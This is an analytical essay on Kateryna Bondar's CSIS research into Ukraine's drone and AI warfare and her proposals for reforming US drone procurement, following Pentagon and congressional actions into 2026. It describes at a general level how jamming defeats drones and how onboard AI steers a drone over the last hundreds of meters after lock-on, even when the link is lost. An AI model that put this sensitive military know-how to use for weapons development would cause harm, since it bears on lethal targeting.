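# Kateryna Bondar's policy lessons for the United States from Ukraine's drone and AI warfare

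## Testing at the front and training AI on combat data, 2024 to early 2025

Kateryna Bondar is a researcher in the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She writes about how Ukraine develops, buys and uses drones and military AI in its war with Russia, and since 2024 she has made recommendations for the US armed forces based on that war. According to her CSIS biography, she advised the Ukrainian government on reforms in defense, finance and innovation. Before that she managed technical assistance projects in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and from 2014 to 2018 she worked on government reform in Kyiv. This experience probably helps explain her access to Ukrainian officers, officials and drone makers, whose accounts provide much of her evidence.

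### Drones, jamming and how the Pentagon buys

The most common weapon in Bondar's work is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot watches its camera feed through goggles and often steers it straight into the target. At a May 2025 event, published as CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), she put the average price at $200 to $1,000 and the range at 5 to 15 kilometers. Soldiers can fit the same frame with a bomb, a camera or a radio relay.

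One-way attack drones fly long distances and explode on arrival. Russia's main type is the Iranian Shahed-136, which it now builds as the Geran-2. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones who spoke at the same event, gave ranges from several hundred to over 1,500 kilometers and prices between $20,000 and $70,000.

Both kinds rely on radio or satellite signals, which electronic warfare attacks. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands or the GPS signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequency, while spoofing feeds the drone false signals. Bondar describes the effects in a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters, so FPV pilots tend to lose their drones just as they close in. Ukrainian jammers interfere with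 Ukrainian drones too. A drone can also lose its signal without any jamming when it drops behind a hill or a building. Some crews now avoid radio altogether by flying drones that unspool a fiber-optic cable behind them, though these carry a smaller payload.

The Pentagon's normal way of buying weapons suits a slower contest and is tolerable for ships and aircraft that stay in service for decades. A military service first writes a requirement, which states what the new system must be able to do. Once officials approve it, the service requests money in a budget it starts preparing about two years before it can spend anything. Congress grants that money in legal categories called colors of money (research, procurement, operations), each usable only for its own purpose, so a unit with funds to buy drones cannot simply spend them on redesigning the drones. A purchase that has its own approved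 place in the long-term budget is called a program of record.

Small drones built to old military requirements can fail badly in combat, as the American company Skydio found. It built its X2 drone to requirements from the early 2010s, meant for Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare, so the radio used fixed frequencies. When the X2 reached Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers cut its link, and Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian troops suffered. The company's staff told Bondar that they had warned of this weakness.

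### Bringing American makers to the front

Bondar gave her first advice to Washington in *Closing the Loop*, a CSIS article that seems to date from 2024, judging by the budgets and contracts it cites. The Pentagon was already trying to buy more commercial drones. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, kept a list of approved models called Blue UAS. The Replicator program had $1 billion for cheap unmanned systems. The Army had a program of record for small quadcopters and was asking for $21.1 million to buy 540 of them, or about $39,000 each, though Bondar gives an expected price of $65,000. Either price would buy dozens of FPV drones.

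Bondar complained that all this effort went into buying drones, and almost none into finding out how they performed against an enemy who adapts. Ukrainian drone operators told her that each side often needs less than a week to learn how to fool the other's image recognition. Laying tires on top of a tank can be enough. Representatives of the Ukrainian armed forces said that American drones with autonomous features, recently tested in the United States, disappeared soon after flying over the forests of Kharkiv. The vision software could not pick out objects in an unbroken "ocean" of green, and GPS jamming made navigation even harder. Bondar does not say how many drones this involved or who made them, so the account does not show how often American testing fails in this way.

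Bondar's source Chris Bonzagni says American test ranges make firms wait months and pay heavily, especially for tests against jamming. Bonzagni managed programs at DIU and helped found Blue UAS. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Drone Tactics Are Rewriting US Military Strategy in Real Time* mentions that he now consults for defense startups. His clients would gain from easier access to the ranges, but DIU's experience supports his main point. In mid-2025 it spent four days in Alaska testing cheap long-range drones under jamming. According to ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*, Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, told reporters afterwards, "We are just really far behind, and we have to catch up."

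Bondar writes that Ukrainian firms changed their technology faster than the Russians did, though they did not necessarily start with better technology. She gives three reasons for this speed, the first of which is easy access to test ranges. The Iron Range, which the general staff and the Ministry of Strategic Industries had just opened, gives manufacturers quick feedback while they are still designing. A site that drone makers call the Donetsk Zone has artillery craters, hills and flat ground, where they can test equipment in conditions similar to combat.

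Many units repair and modify drones in small workshops at the front, sometimes in the trenches. An engineer there can watch a drone fly, talk to its pilot and change the software without sending anything back to the factory. Officers and manufacturers both told Bondar that this restrains engineers, who like to add features and AI that nobody needs, and soldiers used to large weapon systems, who ask for something too complicated.

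The companies also keep their main development offices in safer Ukrainian cities, where soldiers can visit and explain what they want. Oleksiy Babenko, founder of the drone maker Vyriy Drone, said this quick exchange and continuing training raised accuracy from 10% to 70–80% in a single upgrade cycle.

Most American companies, including Skydio, AeroVironment and Red Cat, donated small numbers of drones and made short trips to Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told Bondar that a manufacturer who drops off a product and leaves is of little use to them.

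Bondar proposed that American firms open offices in Ukraine and staff them with engineers from both countries. The Ukrainians would turn soldiers' needs into specifications and support the drones in use, while the Americans would make sure the US factory could build to those specifications. Skydio was already hiring a small team in Ukraine. The cost is a serious obstacle for a young company. So are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons and related know-how, which limit what American engineers may work on abroad.

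Her other proposal would spare startups a permanent office. It runs as follows:

1. The Ukrainian armed forces identify a need.
2. DIU, or a private organization, quickly looks for candidates among American drone makers.
3. The drones go to Ukraine for a short trial under battlefield-like conditions, and Ukrainian representatives report on how they did.
4. The best go to fighting units for one to three months. A product manager in the country passes on feedback as it comes in, and the maker updates the software.
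5. The drones that perform best win US contracts for delivery to Ukraine, and Replicator, Blue UAS or another American program can then consider them.

If countermeasures arrive within a week, a drone in the fourth step's trial of one to three months will face several rounds of them, so the trial will measure how quickly the company can respond. A few days on a range cannot measure that. The last step is the weakest, because a drone chosen for a Ukrainian need may match no American requirement, and Bondar does not explain which type of appropriation would pay for the trials or how a success in Ukraine would become a program of record.

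Her March 2025 report describes a case close to this scheme. The American firm Shield AI sent a few of its V-BAT reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in the summer of 2024. In a demonstration later that year, the aircraft flew against seven powerful jammers at once on a test range. Ukrainian troops then launched it from about 40 kilometers behind the front and flew it a further 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air defense missiles and passed on the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200, but Shield AI could build only 120 a year. Although this account comes largely from the company, it suggests that a good trial at the front can quickly produce an order, and that manufacturing capacity may then delay delivery.

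### What the drone units taught her

Someone in the military has to run such trials and pass on the results. Bondar examined who does this in Ukraine in *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, a CSIS article written after September 2024. The largest of her three examples is the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces that President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in February 2024 and a law established that September. The others are Typhoon, a National Guard unit that operates only unmanned systems in support of combat brigades, and a ground-robot unit inside the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion.

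All three developed from the bottom up. Drone pilots were already trading advice and dealing directly with manufacturers before they had an official structure, and the people who now command the units have long combat experience. The Unmanned Systems Forces keep in touch with 90 percent of Ukraine's makers of unmanned systems and have brought more than 170 systems into frontline use. They also turn the pilots' lessons into doctrine for units from squad to battalion.

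The best example comes from the Da Vinci Wolves, who wanted their remotely operated gun turret, the ShaBlia, to advance under fire without a crew during the battle for Bakhmut. The turret's maker worked with the producer of a wheeled platform to mount the turret on it. A later improvement let soldiers control it with a Steam Deck, a handheld games console.

Bondar draws fairly modest lessons from this for foreign militaries. She advises them to have manufacturers train operators directly, put veterans of drone warfare in charge, and appoint people to collect good practices and turn them into guidelines for every service. She also thinks that specialized units can speed up purchases because they get soldiers and developers talking to each other. She does not advise the United States to create its own drone branch. She also does not compare brigades that had such units with brigades that did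 not, so her article explains how the units work but not how much they improve results in combat.

### From battlefield footage to a chip on a drone

Feedback from the front can also be used to train AI, which Bondar discussed in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, published by CSIS in November 2024. AI on the battlefield was then still largely experimental and mostly supported human decisions. Ukraine had no long-term strategy for it and too little computing power and money. Russian forces had once taken a month or more to respond to a Ukrainian innovation, but industry executives told Bondar that two or three days might now be enough.

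In her March 2025 report, Bondar explains how Ukrainian developers try to keep up. They take computer vision models that anyone can download and retrain them on images of the war. Many of those images come from Avengers, a team in the Ministry of Defence that works on Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. The team started in 2022 with footage from roadside cameras, when Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways. Once the front stabilized, that footage became much less useful, and the team turned to drone video, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects vary far more.

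People have to label each object in such video before a model can learn from it. Volunteers and companies did much of this work, so Avengers wrote common rules for labeling and combined the results in one large dataset. For testing, Avengers keeps a separate set of images that don't appear in the training data, including tanks in unusual colors, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. A model that has only memorized its training images will do badly on these.

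A drone maker can then ask for the part of the dataset that suits its product, such as footage from a certain altitude or type of camera. The result is a small model for a narrow task. In the team's experience, small models were more accurate on drone footage than a single large one, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar said that training takes place on government computers and that only the finished software leaves them, encrypted so that Russia cannot easily copy it from a captured drone. ZIR System, one of her case studies, instead trains its target recognition on open-source data.

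The software runs on a module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that has a computer and often a camera. One from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The module analyzes the video on board, so the drone needs no radio link for this step.

In a typical strike, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target and confirms it. The pilot then flips a switch, and the software tracks the target on camera and steers the drone toward it for the last 100 to 1,000 meters. A portable jammer covers 200 to 300 meters, and the software can lock on from outside that range, so losing the link no longer stops the attack. One widely used system, the VGI-9, can also hold altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed zone earlier in the flight.

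Bondar stresses that a human makes the decision to attack, and her case studies support this for the choice of target. After lock-on, the human has less control. A VGI-9 pilot can make slight corrections while the connection lasts, but if it fails, the drone continues on its own, and someone who notices a mistake at that point may be unable to stop the strike.

### One or two drones instead of eight or nine

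In the report's best-known finding, Bondar writes that autonomous navigation over this last stretch of flight raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that a crew can often achieve with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine. If that holds, a module for under $100 saves several drones per target and shortens training, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in less than a day.

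The number of drones needed per success follows from the success rate, so it does not confirm that rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones for one success. That is a little over eight drones at a 12 percent success rate, and between one and two at 70 to 80 percent.

The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, the improvement would be 1.4 to 2.7 times, well short of the "three to four times" in her summary. Success here means arriving within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the software will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a point where the hit destroys it.

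The figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reports that several interviewees from different organizations agreed on the numbers, which is useful evidence because these people see far more strikes than any outside analyst. But she does not give the number of missions or compare similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Some of her sources also sell the product, so they have an incentive to report good results. The Kyiv Independent has described how the American firm Anduril used its "success in Ukraine" to pitch new drones at an Army trade show in Washington.

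In *Closing the Loop*, Babenko credited feedback and training for a jump from 10% to 70–80%. Bondar's March 2025 report attributes almost exactly the same improvement to autonomous navigation. Both may have contributed, and a single upgrade may well have included new software, but the interviews don't show how much each contributed. The Pentagon would need that comparison to decide whether to spend money on AI modules or on engineers at the front.

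The sample was also small. Ukraine contracted nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, though Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

### Who may train on the data

In her November 2024 report, Bondar urged Ukraine to write clear rules for sharing combat data with approved developers. She urged the United States to help, drawing on its experience of exchanging military data with allies. She also suggested that Ukraine could sell other countries, NATO and private firms access to the data.

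Ukraine has since opened the data to allies, though it is unknown whether Bondar's advice played any part. On March 12, 2026, its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use the data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Britain was the first to gain access, under an agreement of August 24, 2026 that lets it use Avengers AI Labs, the platform that grew out of the Avengers team's work. In return, Ukraine receives help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). The two countries will also explore low-power AI chips for future drones.

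Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames and that Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data only after a delay, to protect troops who are still fighting. Companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, an inspector general at the Ukrainian ministry, explained that developers submit their training code to the platform and the training happens there.

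Denmark followed in November 2026. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Danish forces train models on the same frames. Singsit's *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (2026) calls the document a letter of intent, so Danish access may not become routine for some time. The United States does not appear to have announced a comparable deal.

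Kyiv keeps the footage at home partly for bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, point out that a partner who could copy the videos would have less reason to come back than one who needs continued access to the platform to keep its models current. They think the United States should want such access because its own combat data comes mostly from overhead surveillance and from wars against weaker opponents, and bears little resemblance to a large conventional war full of drones. They concede that battlefield data loses value as the fighting changes and that synthetic data is improving.

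The delay protects soldiers, but if the operators Bondar cites are right that either side can fool a model in under a week, some of a foreign company's training data will already be out of date. A company with engineers near the front would see new ways of fooling its models sooner.

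## Buying drones the way Ukraine does: the July 2025 report

Bondar's plan for trials at the front did not explain who would pay for a drone that succeeded in Ukraine but matched no American requirement. On July 18, 2025, she addressed this in CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and drone makers and with American commanders, purchasing offices and investors. She argues that the Pentagon should set up a second purchasing system for drones alongside the one it uses for ships and aircraft. This system, which she calls commercial-first acquisition, would have its own budget and simpler rules and would buy nearly finished products from commercial firms.

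### Ukraine's second purchasing track

When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukrainian units could not buy FPV drones through official channels because the military's equipment list did not include them, so volunteers raised money and bought them. Ukroboronprom, the state conglomerate that had inherited the Soviet arms factories, could not produce cheap drones in large numbers. Bondar also describes collusion between ministry officials and factory managers, who kept failing projects going because both sides benefited from the funding.

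In 2023 the government bypassed them by setting aside 30 billion hryvnias for commercial drones, putting a communications security agency outside the Ministry of Defence in charge of the money, and writing simpler purchasing rules. The sum was almost twice what the state invested that year in new weapons from its own arms industry.

On this track, a company starts from a problem that soldiers describe and builds a prototype at its own expense, though the state offers grants of up to 8 million hryvnias (about $200,000 at the exchange rate Bondar uses). The ministry gets involved once the prototype works. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the commission that evaluates it and have a decisive say in whether it goes on the approved list. The government then pays the full market price, even if the company is still improving the product, and the company recovers its development costs from those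 sales.

Nearly 700 military units may buy directly from the list, without waiting for an annual procurement plan. In December 2024 the government approved transferring 27 billion hryvnias to units over 11 months. Split evenly, that would give each unit a little under $1 million, enough for roughly 1,900 FPV drones at $500 each. Local authorities can add money from their own budgets, and in 2023 they gave 16 billion hryvnias.

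Two government platforms connect soldiers with companies. Brave1 publishes problems from the front and runs hackathons and open calls for prototypes. Its staff told Bondar they know of about 85 percent of the defense technology products under development in Ukraine. DOT-Chain is an online marketplace where units order drones, write reviews and ask for repairs, while the Defense Procurement Agency pays the manufacturers and monitors delivery. The marketplace began with 1 billion hryvnias for ten brigades, and more than 80 producers applied to join.

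Before the invasion, Ukraine needed about 11 years on average to acquire a new capability. Bondar puts the average since then at 18 months, and at as little as six months for small expendable systems. The drop is hard to dismiss, but she does not list the programs behind either average. Small drones are simpler than much of what the state factories used to develop, which could explain part of the difference. Companies also do the early work before the ministry gets involved, so if the count now starts later, some of the improvement comes from the change in counting.

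### Adding up 165 billion hryvnias

Bondar writes that nearly one-third of Ukraine's spending on weapons and military equipment in 2025 went to unmanned systems from commercial firms. She adds three sums:

- 110 billion hryvnias that the Ministry of Defence planned to spend on drones, out of a total acquisition budget of nearly 500 billion
- 47 billion already allocated to the communications security agency
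- 8 billion more that the cabinet gave the agency in February 2025

The total is 165 billion hryvnias (about $4 billion), which is 33 percent of 500 billion. But only 110 billion of that comes out of the ministry's budget. If the agency's 55 billion is extra money, it should also be added to the 500 billion, and the share is then 165 out of 555 billion, or about 30 percent. "Nearly one-third" fairly describes either result, although two-thirds of the drone money was still only planned when she wrote.

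Her further claim, that the share approaches half once local budgets and volunteers are included, is much harder to support. Reaching 50 percent would take another 225 billion hryvnias and reaching 45 percent would take more than 150 billion, far more than the 16 billion from local authorities. Bondar warns that much military spending is secret and that the government often moves money during the year, so the true share could be higher or lower.

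### What she asks the Pentagon to change

Bondar's most important recommendation is a single drone fund that covers research, procurement and maintenance, instead of separate "colors of money" for each, and is available outside the normal budget cycle. She wants this because a drone that needs new software every month never really leaves development.

Part of it would go to combatant commands and operational units, which now receive money for pay, operations and maintenance but not for buying weapons. Commanders told her that they had found commercial products that would solve their problems but could not buy them because the products matched no existing requirement, and many requirements were more than five years old. Under her plan, units would choose from a preapproved catalog, like Blue UAS but much bigger.

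She would also replace the requirements, which can run to hundreds of pages and favor the few large contractors able to meet them all. Soldiers would write a problem statement of no more than three pages describing what they need to achieve. The only technical condition would be that the product works with military networks.

Her best American example is PEO Digital, the Navy office that buys digital services. Users submit needs through an online ticketing system, and staff remove duplicates and assign resources. The office told CSIS that this cut the average requirements cycle from three years to three months. It also reported that one AI analytics firm went from proposal to a contract in use within seven months. Both results concern software and digital services. A drone also needs a factory, spare parts and safety checks for its explosives, so the time savings may be smaller.

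Companies would enter Bondar's track at technology readiness level (TRL) 6 or 7, which on a scale of 1 to 9 means a prototype ready for trial in realistic conditions. The rule is meant to keep the Pentagon from paying for years of development that leads nowhere. Bondar cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. It covered seven projects that had started with immature technology on a purchasing route meant to be fast, and none was ready for production or fielding when its time on that route ended.

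The default contract would be an other transaction (OT), a flexible agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. A small firm could then sell to the military without first setting up the special accounting system that those rules require. But OTs are exempt from some competition laws too, so the government depends more on the skill of its negotiators. Bondar recommends training negotiators specifically in writing OTs.

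Security rules can exclude a firm of fewer than ten people before anyone tests its drone. For early tests, Bondar would drop the less critical requirements for staff clearances, secure facilities, cybersecurity checks and control over where parts come from. She also wants faster access to test ranges, where companies often wait six months to a year, and permission for more realistic jamming. If American regulations make that impossible, she suggests testing in Ukraine.

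Finally, one digital platform would publish the problem statements, receive proposals and store test results for every service to see. The Pentagon already had several such sites, including Tradewinds and Digital OnRamp, but few people used them. Bondar would make the new platform mandatory and count its use in performance reviews.

### The price of a mission

Bondar wants the Pentagon to compare drones by the cost of completing a mission. By that measure, a more expensive drone can be the cheaper choice. Suppose a plain drone costs *c*, and a mission takes *n* plain drones or *m* drones with AI guidance. The AI guidance is then worth buying if it adds no more than *c*(*n*/*m* − 1) to the price of each drone.

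Bondar found earlier that one or two AI drones can replace eight or nine plain ones. At that rate, adding AI to a drone is worth three to eight times the price of a plain drone. For a $500 FPV drone, that is $1,500 to $4,000, while the guidance modules she described cost $50 to $100.

The best pilots gain much less. If the module raises a pilot's success rate from 50 to 70 percent, the improvement is worth only 40 percent of the drone's price. On a $200 drone that is $80, which covers the cheapest module but not one that costs $100.

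The baseline of eight or nine drones may also be too pessimistic. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, cites an estimate by Ukraine's drone forces that damaging one target costs $850 on average, while eight plain drones at $500 each would cost $4,000. The average probably includes reusable bombers and AI-guided drones, so it doesn't refute Bondar's figure, but it suggests the typical saving is smaller.

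American manufacturers could use the same method to defend a high price. A $4,000 drone that did the work of eight plain FPVs would cost the same as them, but two $500 drones, each with a $100 module, would do the job for $1,200. The Pentagon would have to compare each product with the cheapest good alternative.

### A memo eight days earlier

Several of these ideas were already Pentagon policy when the report appeared. On June 6, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on supplying US forces with large numbers of cheap American-made drones. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the order as the first in a series of steps that led to the Drone Dominance Program, a large purchasing effort. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*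 (2025), which he signed on July 10, eight days before Bondar published her report of the same title.

Hegseth allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy and test small drones, including prototypes, as long as the drones stayed off the department's networks. He reclassified small drones as consumables and withdrew two purchasing policies that a military official described to Breaking Defense as "overly restrictive and burdensome." He also called for small purchases every few months based on broad minimum requirements, at least three national ranges for drone training, and a searchable list of approved drones with user ratings.

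This is close to Bondar's advice on unit purchases, problem statements and the catalog. However, Hegseth wrote that new technologies "require new funding lines" without creating one, and he told the services to cover testing and training in their own budgets. A colonel could now approve a purchase and still have no suitable funds for it.

### Congress keeps the colors of money

The Army tried to get around this in its fiscal 2026 budget request, which proposed merging $2 billion worth of budget lines for drones, drone defense and electronic warfare (Minadeo, 2025, *Army aims to extend agile funding to all PAEs amid congressional pushback*). Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll called the effort to convince lawmakers a "holy war" (Army Times, *Army Secretary in 'holy war' with Congress over budget flexibility*).

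In January 2026, congressional appropriators approved all 13 mergers of budget lines that the Army wanted, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). But they saw no convincing case for a single color of money. They also refused to raise the limit on how much procurement money the Army can move without notifying them, which would have gone from $15 million to $50 million. They thought the Pentagon should first make full use of the flexibility it already had. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) quotes their judgment that the Army's plan was "unlikely to improve program execution."

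A merged line makes it easier to switch from one drone to another, but procurement money still cannot pay for research. Bondar's central recommendation therefore failed its first serious test in Congress. Ukraine's cabinet, by contrast, can add billions of hryvnias for drones by its own decision in the middle of a war. American lawmakers would give up a power they use to supervise the military in peacetime, and Bondar offers them little in return beyond the promise of speed. Her suggestion to start with a pilot project for small drones may have the best chance. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY ‘27* (2026) reports that the Army still plans to ask for more flexible funding in its fiscal 2028 request.

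### Who pays before the first order

Ukrainian companies risk their own money because their customer is fighting a war and buys in huge numbers. American startups can't count on such orders. In November 2025 the KSE Institute found that test deployments and certifications in the United States had not led to mass purchases, because there was no sustained demand. It recommended committing several billion dollars over several years.

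Bondar proposes that units pay full price for pilot projects, so that a firm earns something before it wins a program of record. That would help, but sales of a few dozen prototypes will not pay for a factory. She also points to the space industry, where companies such as SpaceX developed alongside government programs. But by her own account, the government gave those companies funding to prove themselves, so they are a weak precedent for leaving early development to private investors.

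Demand has grown since. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for its drone initiative, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. That includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, about four times the Ukrainian total that Bondar calculated. Hegseth is seeking roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. He describes this as a one-time investment. If Congress approves the money, firms will have good reason to develop drones now but can be less sure of orders in 2030.

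### Hundreds of buyers, one manager

If hundreds of American units bought their own drones, they could end up with equipment that does not work together, needs different spare parts and costs more than it would in bulk. Bondar relies on the approved catalog and the network condition to prevent this, and on shared test results to keep units from repeating each other's mistakes. She also expects commanders to choose carefully when they spend their own funds. These safeguards are sensible, but she gives no figures on prices, duplicate purchases or fraud among Ukraine's 700 buyers, which is a notable gap given how much corruption she found in the old system.

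She does not claim that Ukraine is a "one-to-one template." She would keep fighter jets, submarines and other large programs on the traditional track so that a failed experiment would not disrupt them. The limits of the commercial track are less clear, because she lists early-stage hypersonic weapons as candidates for it, which hardly fits a rule of buying only mature prototypes.

The Pentagon moved toward central control in 2026. Hegseth's June 29 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), put one official in charge of buying most types of drones and drone defenses. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The manager can direct the services' drone budgets and tell their contracting offices to use OTs. Existing major programs stay outside the manager's authority, much as Bondar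 proposed. Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) described the change as a loss of power for the services. In August the Navy created a similar office and, in *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (U.S. Navy, 2026), blamed slow deliveries on years of fragmented requirements and purchasing. That fragmentation arose among purchasing offices rather than combat units, but it shows why the Pentagon might hesitate to add hundreds of buyers.

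A central office can still let soldiers choose their drones, as Ukraine's procurement agency does with DOT-Chain. The closest American equivalent is the Drone Marketplace, which the Pentagon opened to all services in August 2026. Units can use it to compare vetted drones by price, range and user rating (Winkler 2026, *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality*). The Army's version had opened in March and recorded more than $750 million in sales by mid-August. The June memo bars anyone from starting another drone marketplace without the manager's approval, which comes close to creating the single platform Bondar wanted, at least for purchases.

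On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that is to combine buying drones with using them. He said "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and the Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027. In a memo the same day, Hegseth promised that the portfolio manager's office would "push decisions and dollars to the edge of our operational forces" (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Evangelista, who now leads purchasing there, helped start Tradewinds, one of the platforms Bondar had found underused. Ukraine's units receive their own drone money, but the June memo leaves American drone budgets with the services, under the portfolio manager's direction. The manager will therefore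 largely determine how much of that money reaches the units.

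## The American industrial base, Chinese parts and a possible war with China, late 2025 to 2026

Bondar has written less about the American companies that build drones than about the Pentagon, which buys them. Her most direct advice to the companies comes from a March 2025 CSIS panel, *Defense Industrial Base Lessons from Russia-Ukraine*, where she called for closer ties between the American and Ukrainian defense industries. Ukraine needs American investment and technology, and American firms could learn from Ukraine how to make cheap weapons that an army can afford to lose. She conceded that Ukraine's drones may not involve much invention, and that the novelty is mostly in how Ukrainians apply existing technology and keep its cost down.

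### Working with Ukrainian firms

Mark Valentine, who runs Skydio's government business, told the same panel how the company recovered from the failure of its X2 drone. Skydio sent teams of 20 to 30 engineers and other specialists to Ukraine every other month, then monthly, and then opened a permanent office there because the visits were too slow. The engineers developed a radio that hops between frequencies on several bands. They countered GPS jamming with the camera-based navigation that already kept the drone from hitting trees. The work took about a year, and the drone passed two Ukrainian ministries' electronic warfare tests in mid-2024. By the time of the panel, Ukrainian agencies had asked for thousands.

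This is good evidence for Bondar's advice to put engineers near the front, though few startups could fly 20 people to Ukraine every month.

Export rules are another obstacle. Valentine complained that a small drone with a thermal camera needs an export license, although anyone can buy the camera on Amazon. He wanted Washington to loosen the rules, or at least speed up licenses for partners such as Ukraine. Skydio would profit from either change, but Phillip Karber, a professor of military strategy on the panel who does not sell drones, also called the rules a nightmare.

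Bondar's proposals for joint production are older and were mainly about supplying Ukraine. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, Bondar (2023) recommended joint ventures between Ukrainian and Western arms companies. *Coproduction in Ukraine too hard?*, Bondar's Breaking Defense op-ed, probably from the same year, suggested putting the shared factories in NATO countries, which would benefit from hosting them. Karber's estimate that Russian missiles had hit about 43 percent of Ukraine's defense plants shows the danger of building there.

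Joint production has had mixed results. The New Europe Center, a Ukrainian think tank, finds that Ukraine has only a handful of joint companies, most of which do maintenance and make spare parts despite big production plans. Factories in the European Union mostly serve Kyiv's needs and depend on partner governments' aid to Ukraine, according to OSW's *Build with Ukraine* (2026). Neither arrangement yet supplies cheap drones to the countries that fund it.

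The commercial track that Bondar proposed in July 2025 would still let large contractors compete for drone orders, but it would remove the advantage they get from long requirements documents.

### Advice for European governments

Her best-documented case of paying for production is the "Danish model" in Europe, in which allies pay Ukrainian manufacturers to arm Ukraine. She briefed the Helsinki Commission, a US government commission on European security, about the model on December 10, 2025, according to the commission's *From Production to Procurement* (2025). Early in 2024, those manufacturers could produce about $20 billion worth of weapons a year, but the Ukrainian government could afford only about $6 billion.

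Bondar, in *From Production to Procurement*, explains the original procedure:

1. Denmark names a sum and the kinds of weapons it is willing to finance.
2. Ukraine's General Staff identifies the most urgent needs, and the Ministry of Defense proposes mature products from companies with a good delivery record.
3. Danish officials examine each company's finances, ownership and prices, and inspect its factory.
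4. The ministry signs the contract, and Denmark puts the money into a separate account that pays the manufacturer.

The whole cycle usually takes two to six months. Denmark's first €50 million bought 18 howitzers, which reached frontline units two months after the agreement. Spending through this and similar schemes rose from about $400 million in 2024 to $6 billion in 2025, and the Ukrainian ministry expected up to $10 billion in 2026.

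In her testimony, Bondar recommends the model as a way to arm Ukraine and limit corruption, but she doesn't advise the Pentagon on how to buy its own weapons. The American problem is nearly the reverse of Ukraine's, because the Pentagon has money for small drones but lacks factories that can make them in large numbers.

The Netherlands signs contracts directly with Ukrainian companies, some of which need 50 to 70 percent of the price in advance. A small American firm with its first big order would also have to buy thousands of motors and batteries before it delivered anything. Bondar's plan to pay full price for pilot projects would not cover those purchases, so the Pentagon may need to offer advance payments too.

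### A billion dollars for small attack drones

The Drone Dominance Program is the Pentagon's main attempt to create an American mass market for small attack drones. A December 2025 Army article describes a plan to spend about $1 billion in four phases, with military operators testing the competing drones. In the first phase, planned for February to July 2026, 12 companies were to supply 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, a total of $150 million. By the last phase, the Pentagon wants five companies to supply 150,000 drones at $2,300 each.

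Rising orders over several phases give companies some of the sustained demand that the KSE Institute found missing, and the falling price pushes them to improve their production methods. But more than half of the first winners will drop out in later phases, and some may already have paid for a factory by then.

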